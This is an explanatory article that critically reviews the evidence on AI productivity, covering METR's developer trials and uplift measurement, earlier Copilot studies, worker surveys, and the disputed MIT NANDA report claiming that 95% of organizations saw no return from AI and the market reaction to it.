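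Such a large error is odd, because the developers' forecasts for work without AI were quite good. Mowshowitz was shocked that they had, if anything, slightly overestimated those times, since programmers usually underestimate them. Perhaps work they had handed to the AI looked harder afterward than it would have beforehand, or perhaps time spent with AI seemed shorter than it was.

AI may have made the work easier, and the programmers may have mistaken this for speed. One programmer said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", and another "didn't really think about some of the problems", but a third programmer noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues took this as a sign that the programmers were getting something of value from it, and doubted that they kept using it only because they misjudged their speed. That seems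 fair, but the 69% measures only whether people continued, not why. They may have found the work easier, believed it was faster, or hoped to get better at using Cursor.

Another participant, the only active maintainer of a large JavaScript project, found that AI made repetitive work more engaging. Getting the agent to write a long series of similar tests with as little help as possible became a kind of game. After the maintainer refined the instructions, the agent would write three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong in a bizarre way and need a fresh start. After looking back over notes on these missteps, the maintainer wasn't surprised that working with AI had been slower even though it felt faster.

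Developers may also overlook the time they spend waiting for the AI. Ruby used to check social media while the AI was working and stay there long after it had finished, though much less during the trial. Another programmer told METR that he "spends time on Twitter" while waiting. Someone who remembers the few minutes the AI took but forgets the ten minutes on Twitter will naturally think the AI was fast.

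None of these explanations has been tested properly, and they could all be partly true. Individual programmers also had little chance of working out the effect on their own work. When Ruby asked METR for a personal result, the estimate ranged from 40% less time to 200% more. It leaned toward a slowdown, but Ruby wasn't sure it disproved the remembered speedup. One of the study's authors agreed that it didn't, because the estimates for individuals were "so, so noisy".

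### How METR presented the result

When METR explained how it chose to present the trial, it described the developers' misjudgment of AI's effect on their speed as a sturdier finding than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero, but even if AI had made no difference, the developers' estimates would still have been off by 20 percentage points. METR also suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models.

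METR nevertheless put the slowdown in the title of its main chart. It was confident it had measured a real effect on these programmers, and thought that merely saying they "overestimate" AI would understate the result. The result was also somewhat in tension with METR's earlier finding that AI could complete increasingly long software tasks, so leaving the slowdown out of the title could have looked like an attempt to protect that earlier work.

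METR had learned from the earlier study that readers miss caveats deep in a paper. Many had taken the study's finding about software tasks that a computer can score automatically as a claim about all tasks. METR expected the new chart to circulate without the paper, so it put as much context as it could into the chart's title and subtitle, including the programmers' experience, the size of the projects and the numbers of people and tasks.

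The paper also has a list of things the trial does not show. The first version had four items, and Becker and colleagues later added the last two below. They say they have no evidence that:

- AI fails to speed up many or most programmers, since their 16 may not be typical;
- AI fails to help people in work other than programming;
- AI will fail to speed up the same kind of programmers in the near future;
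- nobody could get a speedup in this setting with the AI of early 2025, for instance by running several attempts at once and picking the best, or by training a model on the project;
- programmers with much more experience of AI would still be slower;
- AI failed to speed up these programmers on every task.

Ruby thought the third of these would matter soonest. The models had improved so much between February and July 2025 that Ruby found a slowdown believable at the start of the year but much less so by the summer. Ruby thought it would be a mistake to keep citing the result three months later.

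## Earlier trials, and the attempts to repeat METR's

METR's result surprised people partly because earlier trials had found that AI coding tools saved time. One team had measured a saving of 56% and another 21%. Experts' prediction that AI would save METR's 16 programmers almost 40% of their time was well within that range.

### The trials that raised expectations

The 56% figure comes from a trial in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked each of them to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The server had to read the text of a request and return the right file or error code, but didn't have to handle real network traffic. The researchers randomly gave 45 of the freelancers access to GitHub Copilot, a tool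 that suggests code as the user types, and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 could use web search and anything else they liked. The researchers timed each programmer until the code passed 12 automatic tests and paid more for faster work, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking over two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it. That is 56% less time, or about 2.3 times the speed, although Peng and colleagues describe it as "55.8% faster". The 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, so the trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task but leaves the size of the gain very uncertain. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. Peng and colleagues warned that the benefit might differ for other tasks. They also calculated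 that Americans in computer and mathematical jobs earn roughly 2% of GDP, and thought a gain this large across all of them would have a notable effect on economic growth.

Two years later, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tested a task closer to office work. They asked 96 Google engineers to add a service that logs messages from a made-up product, starting from ten files and 474 lines of code that none of them had seen. Half could use three of Google's AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code to fit its new location and wrote code from a plain-English request. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114.

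That is a saving of 16%. The better-known figure of 21% comes from a regression that also accounts for seniority, hours of coding per day and how widely the engineers already used AI. Its interval runs from about 40% less time to 3% more, a range that includes zero effect, although a simpler comparison without those adjustments was statistically significant (p = 0.038). AI probably helped these engineers, but the evidence is weaker than "21% faster" suggests. Paradis and colleagues also acknowledged the risk of bias in testing their own company's tools.

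Cui and colleagues studied ordinary work instead of a set task. According to Paradis and colleagues, Cui's team pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that those with access to Copilot submitted 26% more pull requests. If the developers worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, each one took about 21% less time (1 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 0.79), which happens to match the Google estimate. But developers could also submit more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

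### How these trials differed from METR's

| Study | People | Work | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | A toy web server | Time until tests passed | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One set change to unfamiliar code | Time spent in the editor and related tools | 21% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | Everyday work | Number of pull requests | 26% more |
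| METR's first trial | 16 open-source programmers | 246 tasks of their own, in projects they knew well | Hours of active work, including fixes after review | 19% more time |

AI coding tools improved a great deal between 2022 and 2025, yet the trial with the newest tools was the one that found a slowdown. The setting must therefore matter a lot, unless chance explains the whole difference. In both trials with a set task, everybody was new to the code and started with about as much information about it as the AI had, whereas METR's programmers already had five years' experience with theirs.

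Familiarity with the code is a better explanation than experience in general. Peng and colleagues found that less experienced freelancers gained more from Copilot, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06). Paradis and colleagues estimated that senior engineers gained more, but the estimate was so uncertain that we can learn almost nothing from it (p = 0.71).

The trials also had different standards for finished work. The freelancers were done when their code passed the tests, even if it was badly written. METR's programmers had to satisfy a reviewer on a project whose maintainers would work with the code for years. Peng and colleagues noted that they had not examined code quality, and that Copilot could have made it better or worse.

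Unlike METR's programmers, who overestimated AI's help, the freelancers underestimated how much Copilot helped them. On average they put the gain at 35%, well below the measured gain. People in the group without Copilot, who had only watched a short demonstration, gave the same average. Perhaps both groups were reporting a general impression of the tool, which an hour of use barely changed. People don't always overestimate AI's help, so self-reports can't be corrected by subtracting a standard amount.

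### METR's second trial

METR began its second trial in August 2025, a month after publishing the first. Ten of the original programmers came back and 47 new ones joined, many of them from smaller, newer or less mature projects. The design was otherwise much the same. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported the raw results, which covered more than 800 tasks, over three times as many as in the first trial, in 143 code repositories.

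The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from −38% to +9%. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from −15% to +9%. These estimates mean they worked about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI.

METR wrote the first of these as "a speedup of -18%". The minus sign refers to time, so AI made the returning programmers faster, though a negative speedup is easy to misread as a slowdown. Other people read the sign correctly but ignored what METR wrote about the quality of the data. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained in April about posts presenting the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley went too far in the other direction by writing that developers "won't work without" AI, since 57 of them had agreed to work without it for about half their tasks.

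The change from the first trial looks large for the returning programmers. If AI had slowed these ten by the same 19% as the full group of 16, then the time they took with AI, relative to working without it, fell by almost a third (0.82 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.69). But that assumption is doubtful, because the programmers who came back may have been the ones who had done best with AI the first time.

The new recruits' smaller gain may be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap heavily. On the logarithmic scale, the estimates differ by about 0.16, and the standard error of that difference, calculated from the two intervals, is also about 0.16. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The smaller gain would otherwise be surprising, because AI is supposed to do better on small, new projects, and more of the new recruits worked on those.

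### Which way the missing data pushes the estimates

METR distrusted these results mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from the trial. The programmers who refused to take part presumably expected the most from AI. If their expectations were even roughly right, the trial lost the people with the largest gains, so its estimated saving is too small. The cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made this bias worse.

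The withheld tasks push the estimate in the same direction, and METR doesn't know how much work they involved. Even a small amount could matter. Suppose the new recruits withheld a tenth of their work, measured by how long it would take by hand, and AI would have cut the time for that tenth by 80%. The overall change in completion time would then be

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.20 − 1 ≈ −12%

which is three times the measured saving of 4%.

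This argument depends on programmers knowing which tasks AI is good at. Those in the first trial were badly wrong about AI's average effect but had some idea of where it would help. Withholding tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was, but how much less is far less certain.

Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem for the comparison than withheld ones. When a programmer withholds a task before the coin flip, the remaining tasks are still assigned at random, so the two groups stay comparable. But some programmers were less likely to finish a task after learning they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If programmers mostly gave up on long tasks, the ones they finished without AI were unusually short, which again makes AI look worse.

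Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. A programmer might spend 10 minutes giving an agent instructions, work on something else for 40 minutes while it ran, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. The task took 20 minutes of the programmer's time, but someone who looked only at the start and end times would record 60. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, the record would show no gain from AI, even though the programmer had worked three times as fast. Programmers could also record too little time if they forgot the minutes they spent checking on the agent. METR considers the times unreliable for programmers who ran several agents at once, and it's unclear which error was more common.

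Some programmers said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI. The time saved understates AI's benefit if they used it to write more tests or documentation, for example, and overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code from it.

The comparison may also be biased in AI's favor, because programmers who have worked with AI for a year may be slower without it than they used to be. One of them compared doing too much the old way to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of working with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. These short tasks are very different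 from maintaining software, so the result may not apply to METR's programmers. If it does, they took longer without AI than they would have before AI tools existed, and the comparison exaggerates what they have gained since then.

METR judged that the missing people and tasks mattered most, so its estimates were probably a lower bound on AI's effect on these programmers. It also thought, based on conversations with them, that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right, because although the conversations are weak evidence, the measured change and the likely direction of the bias both support it.

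METR considered fixing the trial by assigning each programmer to use AI for all their tasks or for none, which would remove most of the reason to withhold particular tasks. But even more people would refuse to take part if they risked losing AI altogether, and the comparison would be less precise because programmers differ so much from one another. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to cooperate. Another option was to give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues had done.

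### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People choose different work because they have AI, which would complicate a trial even if everyone cooperated. Cunningham (2025), a member of the team behind the second trial, raised this problem in December. Most participants in the first trial did not yet rely on AI, so they presumably listed tasks they would have done anyway. People in later trials may have already changed what they work on, so two trials with the same design can measure different things.

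In May 2026, METR (2026) dealt with this by separating three kinds of uplift:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times faster a person with AI could do the tasks they would choose without it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is how many times longer the tasks they choose with AI would take without it.
- **Uplift in value** is how many times more their total work is worth, allowing for the change in tasks.

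Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and can fix bugs or build prototypes. A fix is worth 2 points and takes 2 hours with or without AI. A prototype is worth 3 points and takes 10 hours by hand or 1 hour with AI. Nobody needs more than 20 prototypes a week.

Without AI, fixes are worth 1 point per hour and prototypes only 0.3, so the programmer does 20 fixes and no prototypes. With AI, prototypes are worth 3 points per hour. The programmer now builds 20 of them and spends the other 20 hours on 10 fixes.

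| | Fixes | Prototypes | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week chosen without AI | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Week chosen with AI | 10 | 20 | 220 | 40 | 80 |

The uplift on old tasks is 40 ÷ 40, or 1x, because AI doesn't speed up fixes. The uplift on new tasks is 220 ÷ 40, or 5.5x. The value of the week has doubled, so the uplift in value is 2x. A trial that timed this programmer on last year's task list would find no benefit from AI, and one that used this year's list would overstate the uplift in value by almost three times.

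Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the general formulas. Let t₀ and t₁ be the time each kind of task takes without and with AI, and let x₀ and x₁ be how many of each the person chooses to do without and with AI. Let u be the total value of the work. Then, adding up over all kinds of task,

uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ ÷ Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ ÷ Σ t₁x₁

uplift in value = u(x₁) ÷ u(x₀)

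They show that the uplift in value always lies between the other two if people divide their time in the most valuable way and doubling every task doubles the total value. If AI lets someone do their old tasks twice as fast, they could do them all twice in the same time and produce twice the value. If they choose different work instead, it must be worth at least that much, so the uplift in value can't be lower than the uplift on old tasks.

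The upper limit comes from the reverse comparison. Without AI, the programmer in the example could have spent the 40 hours on the new mix of work, but would have completed only 1/5.5 of it, worth about 15 points. They chose fixes worth 40 points instead. The old week was therefore worth more than 1/5.5 of the new one, so the value rose less than 5.5-fold.

The limits are close together when AI speeds up every task by a similar amount, and far apart when it makes a few tasks much faster. In one of METR's examples, an engineer splits the day between documents and pull requests, and AI doubles the speed of pull requests. The uplift is 33% on old tasks and 50% on new ones, so it hardly matters which one a study measures. In a similar example where AI makes pull requests five times faster, the limits are 67% and 200%.

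The ordering's weak point is its assumption that people know how much AI helps them. METR acknowledges that people divide their time according to the uplift they perceive, and that the ordering could reverse if they are wrong. The programmers in its first trial misjudged the effect and kept using a tool that slowed them down. The ordering is more useful as a warning about how to interpret a measurement than as a guarantee that the true value lies between two of them.

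METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that adds little value and that people do only because AI has made it easy. Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them started building personal apps when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 became able to produce a working one from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no personal apps before, even when earlier AI tools made it easier, so they can't have been worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while growth in the wider economy remains modest.

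The same problem can affect estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) calculated that Anthropic's Claude chatbot would raise productivity by roughly 17%. They combined an estimate that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, with an estimate that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. But the 80% comes from tasks people chose to give Claude. It may be accurate for translating a paragraph but far too high for the rest of a translator's job, so METR thinks the 17% is probably too high.

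METR had difficulty translating time saved into value when it tried to estimate gains without a trial. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven technical staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026, and estimated that it made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. Because people had picked these tasks for AI, the figures are close to uplift on new tasks. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real productivity effect, which it believes was substantially lower.

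### Asking workers about value

Researchers can ask people directly about the value of their work, though the answers depend on people's judgment. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as what they had delivered in the past month. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

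The median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3x. This gap fits the theory, because people who spend some of their time on Cadillac tasks should report more speed than value, though METR had expected a bigger gap.

The respondents were not a representative sample. METR found many of them through GitHub, university directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR also examined the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could check public work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

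METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic or too pessimistic. AI may also help less with the kind of work they do.

Respondents' estimates for the past give a better reason for doubt. Asked the same question about each year, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the programmers in METR's first trial believed at the time (20% less time, or 1.25x), but their records showed 0.84x. The 2026 respondents were different people doing different work, so they weren't necessarily wrong, but agreement with an earlier mistaken belief doesn't confirm their estimates.

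METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was equivalent to 29% of their salary. That suggests they value the tools, but it's weaker evidence about productivity because the question was hypothetical, METR had to estimate the salaries, and most of the benefit of faster work goes to the employer.

### Comparing two AI models

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, no participant had to work without AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave everyone the same task, which was to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training). They randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active work.

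People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The design avoids several problems that spoiled the second trial. AI enthusiasts have no reason to stay away, since they use AI throughout, and participants can't withhold the tasks best suited to AI or switch to easier ones.

The 1.8x figure measures only the advantage of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6, not the gain from using AI, because the pilot had no group without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8x, as AI did in METR's first trial, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.4 times as fast as working by hand. The pilot also used a single task, which probably suits AI agents well because a computer can time the script and the agent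 can keep trying until it runs faster. Much research gives no such quick feedback, and the newer model's advantage there could be quite different.

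## The report that 95% of organizations got no return

METR's studies tested whether AI made people faster at particular tasks. The NANDA team, linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined whether companies were getting a return on their AI spending. In *The GenAI Divide*, the team (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) wrote that 95% of organizations were "getting zero return" from generative AI, despite investing $30–40 billion. They never explain how they arrived at the 95%, and the figures they give imply several different success rates.

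### Who wrote it and what they studied

The four authors wrote the report with Project NANDA, which develops protocols (shared technical rules) for AI agents to find and work with one another. Challapally, the lead author, worked at Microsoft. Ramesh Raskar is an MIT professor, Pradyumna Chari was a postdoctoral researcher there, and Chris Pease is an entrepreneur. According to Wiblin (2026), discussing the report on the 80,000 Hours podcast, all four were working on AI agents or the infrastructure for them. The authors describe their findings as preliminary, and the only reviewer they list is Chari, who is also an author.

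Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. Estrada gave larger numbers of 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, which Kahn repeated, but these appear nowhere in the report and may have come from Estrada's conversation with Challapally. The smaller numbers are better to use because they appear in both the report's opening notes and its methods appendix.

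None of these sources is a good basis for a percentage of all organizations. Companies tend to publicize projects that went well, and conference attendees may be unusually keen on new technology. The report acknowledges that organizations willing to talk about their difficulties may be more experimental or more cautious than others. It doesn't explain how the three sources were combined.

The report also defines success in two ways. Next to the main chart, it counts a custom AI tool as successful if users or executives "remarked" that it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity, profit or both. In the appendix, success means that a tool got past the pilot phase and had measurable targets, with the return measured six months after the pilot. If all its users agreed that a tool saved them an hour a day, it would pass the first test but could fail the second if nobody had set a target.

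### Several claims about 5%

The headline "95% of AI pilots fail" merged claims about different things:

| Source | Claim | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, opening summary | 95% of organizations get zero return | Any return |
| The same summary, two sentences later | 5% of integrated pilots succeed | "Millions in value" |
| Their main chart | 5% of organizations succeed with a custom tool (the likeliest reading) | A marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit |
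| The text above the chart | 5% of custom tools succeed | Reaching production, meaning regular use |
| Estrada | About 5% of pilot programs succeed | "Rapid revenue acceleration" |

A pilot that saved $200,000 a year would count as a failure in the second row but quite possibly as a success in the third. It would also fail by Estrada's description, since cutting costs doesn't raise revenue.

It also matters whether the 5% refers to organizations or pilots. Suppose that 20 out of 100 organizations run pilots and five of those organizations succeed. If each of the 20 runs one pilot, 25% of pilots succeed. If each runs five, and the successful organizations have one success apiece, 5% of pilots succeed. The success rate could therefore be 5% for both organizations and pilots, but only if the organizations ran several pilots each. Challapally and colleagues asked executives how many pilots they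 had launched since January 2024 and how many they had deployed at scale, but did not publish the answers, which would show which description is correct.

### From evaluation to production

The main chart has the most detailed figures. It compares general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT with custom AI tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts. The last row below is the third row divided by the second.

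| | General-purpose chatbots | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |
| Implemented, as a share of those that piloted | 80% | 25% |

If these are percentages of all the organizations, then of every 100, 40 had not looked at a custom tool, 40 had looked at one but not piloted it, 15 had piloted one without getting it into production, and five had got one into production. Most of the 95% had therefore never piloted a custom tool. Of the organizations that had, one in four got it into production. The other three in four may have failed or may still have been running their pilots.

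The chart is not clearly labeled, and Raynovich complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that the 5% could refer to all organizations, those that investigated custom tools or only those that piloted them. The first reading is by far the most likely. Challapally and colleagues report that about 83% of chatbot pilots led to implementation, which is close to 40 ÷ 50 and presumably differs only because of rounding, so they must have divided one percentage of all organizations by another. The same calculation for custom tools gives an implementation rate of 25%, but on the same page they write of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", so the mistake began with them rather than with journalists.

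The 25% is not reliable either. According to the report, the chart's figures come from individual interviews and are only "directionally accurate". If they come from the 52 interviews, about ten organizations piloted a custom tool and two or three succeeded, as Wiblin also calculated. For three successes out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. That interval assumes a random sample, which this was not.

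Wiblin was right about the arithmetic but overcorrected when he said that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". The quarter refers to organizations, not applications. A tool could also count as successful if someone said it had improved productivity, even without any measured profit.

### Chatbots and private use

The claim of zero return is even harder to accept because around 40% of the organizations had deployed a chatbot, and interviewees liked them. If one in eight of those deployments brought some return, they would make up 5% of all organizations. Challapally and colleagues set chatbots aside because chatbots "primarily enhance individual productivity, not P&L performance" (profit and loss). Wiblin objected that a company whose staff get more done should be able to sell more or hire fewer people.

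Time saved with AI should be able to raise profit, but it may not. An employee might spend the hour that a chatbot saves on a longer report that nobody needed. Even when the benefit is real, it can be hard to find in the accounts. A head of procurement at a drug company told the researchers that a faster team might get scientists their tools sooner, but that this was "several degrees removed from bottom-line impact". "No measured effect on profit" would have been more defensible than "zero return", although the study doesn't show that 95% of organizations reported even that.

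Many employees also used AI without their employer's involvement. About 40% of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at over 90% of them told the researchers they regularly used personal AI tools for work. The report's chart gives this as 90% of *employees*, which is a much stronger claim. A company with a thousand staff would count toward the 90% of companies if a single employee used ChatGPT every day. Elsewhere the report puts personal use at just over 40% of knowledge workers, which is hard to reconcile with 90% of employees. The reported private use is still a reason to doubt that AI was useless at these companies, since people chose it, and sometimes paid for it, themselves. It doesn't prove that they were more productive, because METR's first trial suggests that people may keep using a tool that slows them down.

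### Why custom tools stalled

Challapally and colleagues blame the problem Challapally described to Estrada, that most AI tools didn't learn or adapt. They call it the "learning gap". Kahn described the gap differently, as people and organizations not understanding how to use the tools. That may also have been a problem, but Challapally and colleagues complained mainly about the tools.

The report describes a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool. The lawyer kept going back to ChatGPT because the specialized tool gave rigid summaries, while the lawyer could steer ChatGPT toward the right answer. The vendor said both used the same underlying technology. But the lawyer wouldn't rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated mistakes the lawyer had already corrected. Other users made a similar distinction, with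 70% preferring AI to a junior colleague for quick jobs such as emails and summaries, but 90% preferring a person for projects lasting weeks.

This is a believable account of AI tools in early 2025, and it fits what METR's programmers said about unwritten knowledge of their projects, but the survey evidence for it is mixed. When respondents rated common obstacles, the top one was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about the quality of the AI's output. The report nevertheless calls it a "myth" that model quality holds AI back. Its evidence for the learning gap comes from a separate question about what kept AI out of core work, where the most common complaint was that it didn't learn from feedback. Output quality and the learning gap could both be real problems, because a tool that doesn't learn from corrections will also produce worse output. But the ratings give no clear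 reason to treat the learning gap as the main problem.

The researchers also thought companies were spending in the wrong places. The best performers saved $2–10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for work such as customer service, while budgets favored sales and marketing. The budget figures came from asking executives to divide an imaginary $100, and the researchers give the share for sales and marketing as roughly 70% in one place and 50% in others. Estrada reported this as more than half of AI budgets going to sales and marketing.

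### Bought and built tools

The finding that companies did better buying AI tools than building their own got almost as much attention. Challapally and colleagues write that partnerships with outside vendors reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools built in-house. Estrada wrote that internal projects succeeded "only one-third as often", and Kahn repeated it, but by these figures they succeeded about half as often.

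It isn't clear that the 33% and 67% are success rates. If they were, the rate for all custom tools should lie between them, well above the 25% from the main chart and far above 5%. Counting deployment as success might explain some of the gap, since a tool can be deployed without having a marked effect. The 67% also covers only vendors whose tools were customized and able to learn, presumably the better ones.

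The figures may instead be shares of deployments rather than success rates. The authors' table gives them as 66% and 33% and labels them "% of Deployments", which suggests that two-thirds of the tools in use had come from vendors. Suppose companies started 75 projects in-house and 25 with vendors, and 12 reached deployment, eight of them bought and four built. Bought tools would make up 67% of deployments, but their success rate would be 32% (8 ÷ 25), against 5% for built ones (4 ÷ 75). The gap in success rates would be sixfold instead of twofold. The authors say that in-house projects were far more common in their sample but have no precise totals, so nobody can calculate the real rates from what they published.

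*The GenAI Divide* warns that companies that buy AI tools may differ from those that build their own in technical ability, appetite for risk or skill at purchasing, so the choice to buy or build may not explain their results. A company with a poor software team, for example, might fail with its own tool and do no better with a vendor's.

### Criticism and replies

The first prominent critic was Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school. In a LinkedIn post that week, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025), Werbach described reading the document several times without finding where the 95% came from. The closest figure was the 5% for custom tools, but a tool that falls short of a "marked and sustained" effect may still bring some return. Werbach also noticed that the researchers' questions for executives included whether they had seen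 a measurable return from any AI project. If 95% had said no, one would expect the report to include that result. Werbach called on NANDA to release the data or retract the report, and added that a lack of evidence that most AI projects fail doesn't mean they succeed.

Raynovich, who runs the research firm Futuriom, made similar points about the missing data and suspected that the report was a marketing exercise. The suspicion has some basis, since Challapally and colleagues conclude that companies need agents with memory, should buy them and have little time left to choose a vendor. They name NANDA among the systems that will make such agents possible. Kahn had also pointed out this interest, but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results. The interest is a reason to want to see the data, though it matters more for the proposed remedy than for the count of stalled projects. msukhareva,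 who writes the newsletter AI Realist, also thought the framing served NANDA's agenda, but judged the method sound, with significant limitations.

Raynovich's own counterevidence is weak. Futuriom had collected more than 130 published case studies in which companies reported gains from AI, and he took this to rule out a 95% failure rate. But a 5% success rate among 2,600 companies would also produce 130 successes. He admits that the collection is biased toward successes.

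The short follow-up is a better objection. The report acknowledges that six months may be too little time to judge a complex system, and gains from a new technology often come well after its adoption. The research ended in June 2025, so any pilot with a full six months of follow-up must have finished by December 2024. Wiblin emphasized this because the AI models of 2024 were far weaker than those available when he spoke in February 2026.

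In late 2025, Raskar and Chari did not answer written questions about the method. Tod Machover, faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, where both worked, called the report "a preliminary, non-peer-reviewed piece" that its authors had posted briefly for comment. In December, MIT's head of media relations, Kimberly Allen, confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part and said that, as far as MIT knew, nobody had submitted the work for peer review.

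The interviews still suggest that by mid-2025 few organizations had a custom AI tool that made an obvious difference, and that chatbots had spread much further, with or without permission. They also provide plausible reasons for that gap. But they can't support a failure rate for AI projects, either 95% or the 75% that the chart implies, and they provide very little evidence of what AI models could do.

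### How the claim spread

Other surveys had reported high failure rates without attracting much attention. Kahn mentions a 2023 finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. The 95% figure carried MIT's name and came when investors were already nervous about AI. Within days, Raynovich had collected headlines from *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Inc.* saying that 95% of AI projects or pilots fail.

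Few of the people repeating the figure could easily check it. Werbach filled in a request form for the report on NANDA's website and received nothing, then came across a copy on LinkedIn. Wiblin said the report wasn't publicly available anywhere when the story began to spread. Some journalists did have it, though. On 19 August, the day after Estrada's article, Virtualization Review (2025) quoted the opening summary and reproduced one of its charts. Having the text gave journalists little protection against being misled, because the "zero return" claim appears in that summary.

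### The fall in technology shares

Technology shares fell that same Tuesday. The technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 1.4% and the S&P 500 lost 0.7%, according to the next morning's newsletter from Fortune (2025). The chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.5%, and the software company Palantir fell 9.4%. Traders blamed the report for some of the decline, according to a *Financial Times* story excerpted in Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks Hit By Concerns Over Future of AI Boom* (2025). One trader at a technology fund told the newspaper that the story "is spooking people", a remark Futurism repeated.

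Journalists offered plenty of other explanations at the time:

- **Sam Altman's warning.** Altman had just said that AI was in a bubble, as Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, reported. Kahn pointed out that the remark was about privately held startups, not the companies whose shares were falling.
- **Interest rates.** NBC News' *Nasdaq tumbles as Jackson Hole jitters hit tech stocks* attributed the fall to nerves before a speech by Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, later that week. Il Sole 24 Ore saw signs that investors were moving into shares that would gain more from rate cuts.
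- **High prices.** Technology shares had risen more than 50% since April, according to the Oman Observer, and cost about 30 times expected earnings. Some investors may simply have been cashing in, a possibility that Futurism took from the broadcaster CNBC.

The timing of the losses only loosely matches that of the report. On Wednesday, the S&P 500 was on course for its fourth loss in a row, according to AP News' *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking* (2025), so the losses had begun the previous Friday, before Estrada's article. Tuesday's drop in the Nasdaq was only its largest in three weeks. The report probably contributed, since traders said it did, but nobody can separate its effect from those of other causes. The damage was small in any case, as the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, fell just 0.16% over the whole of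 August, Fortune (2025) reported on 1 September.

Kahn thought investors were looking for reasons to sell, and that the episode revealed more about them than about AI's likely effect on business. That seems right, because a fall in share prices can show that people believed the report but isn't further evidence that AI projects were failing.

### The figure in 2026

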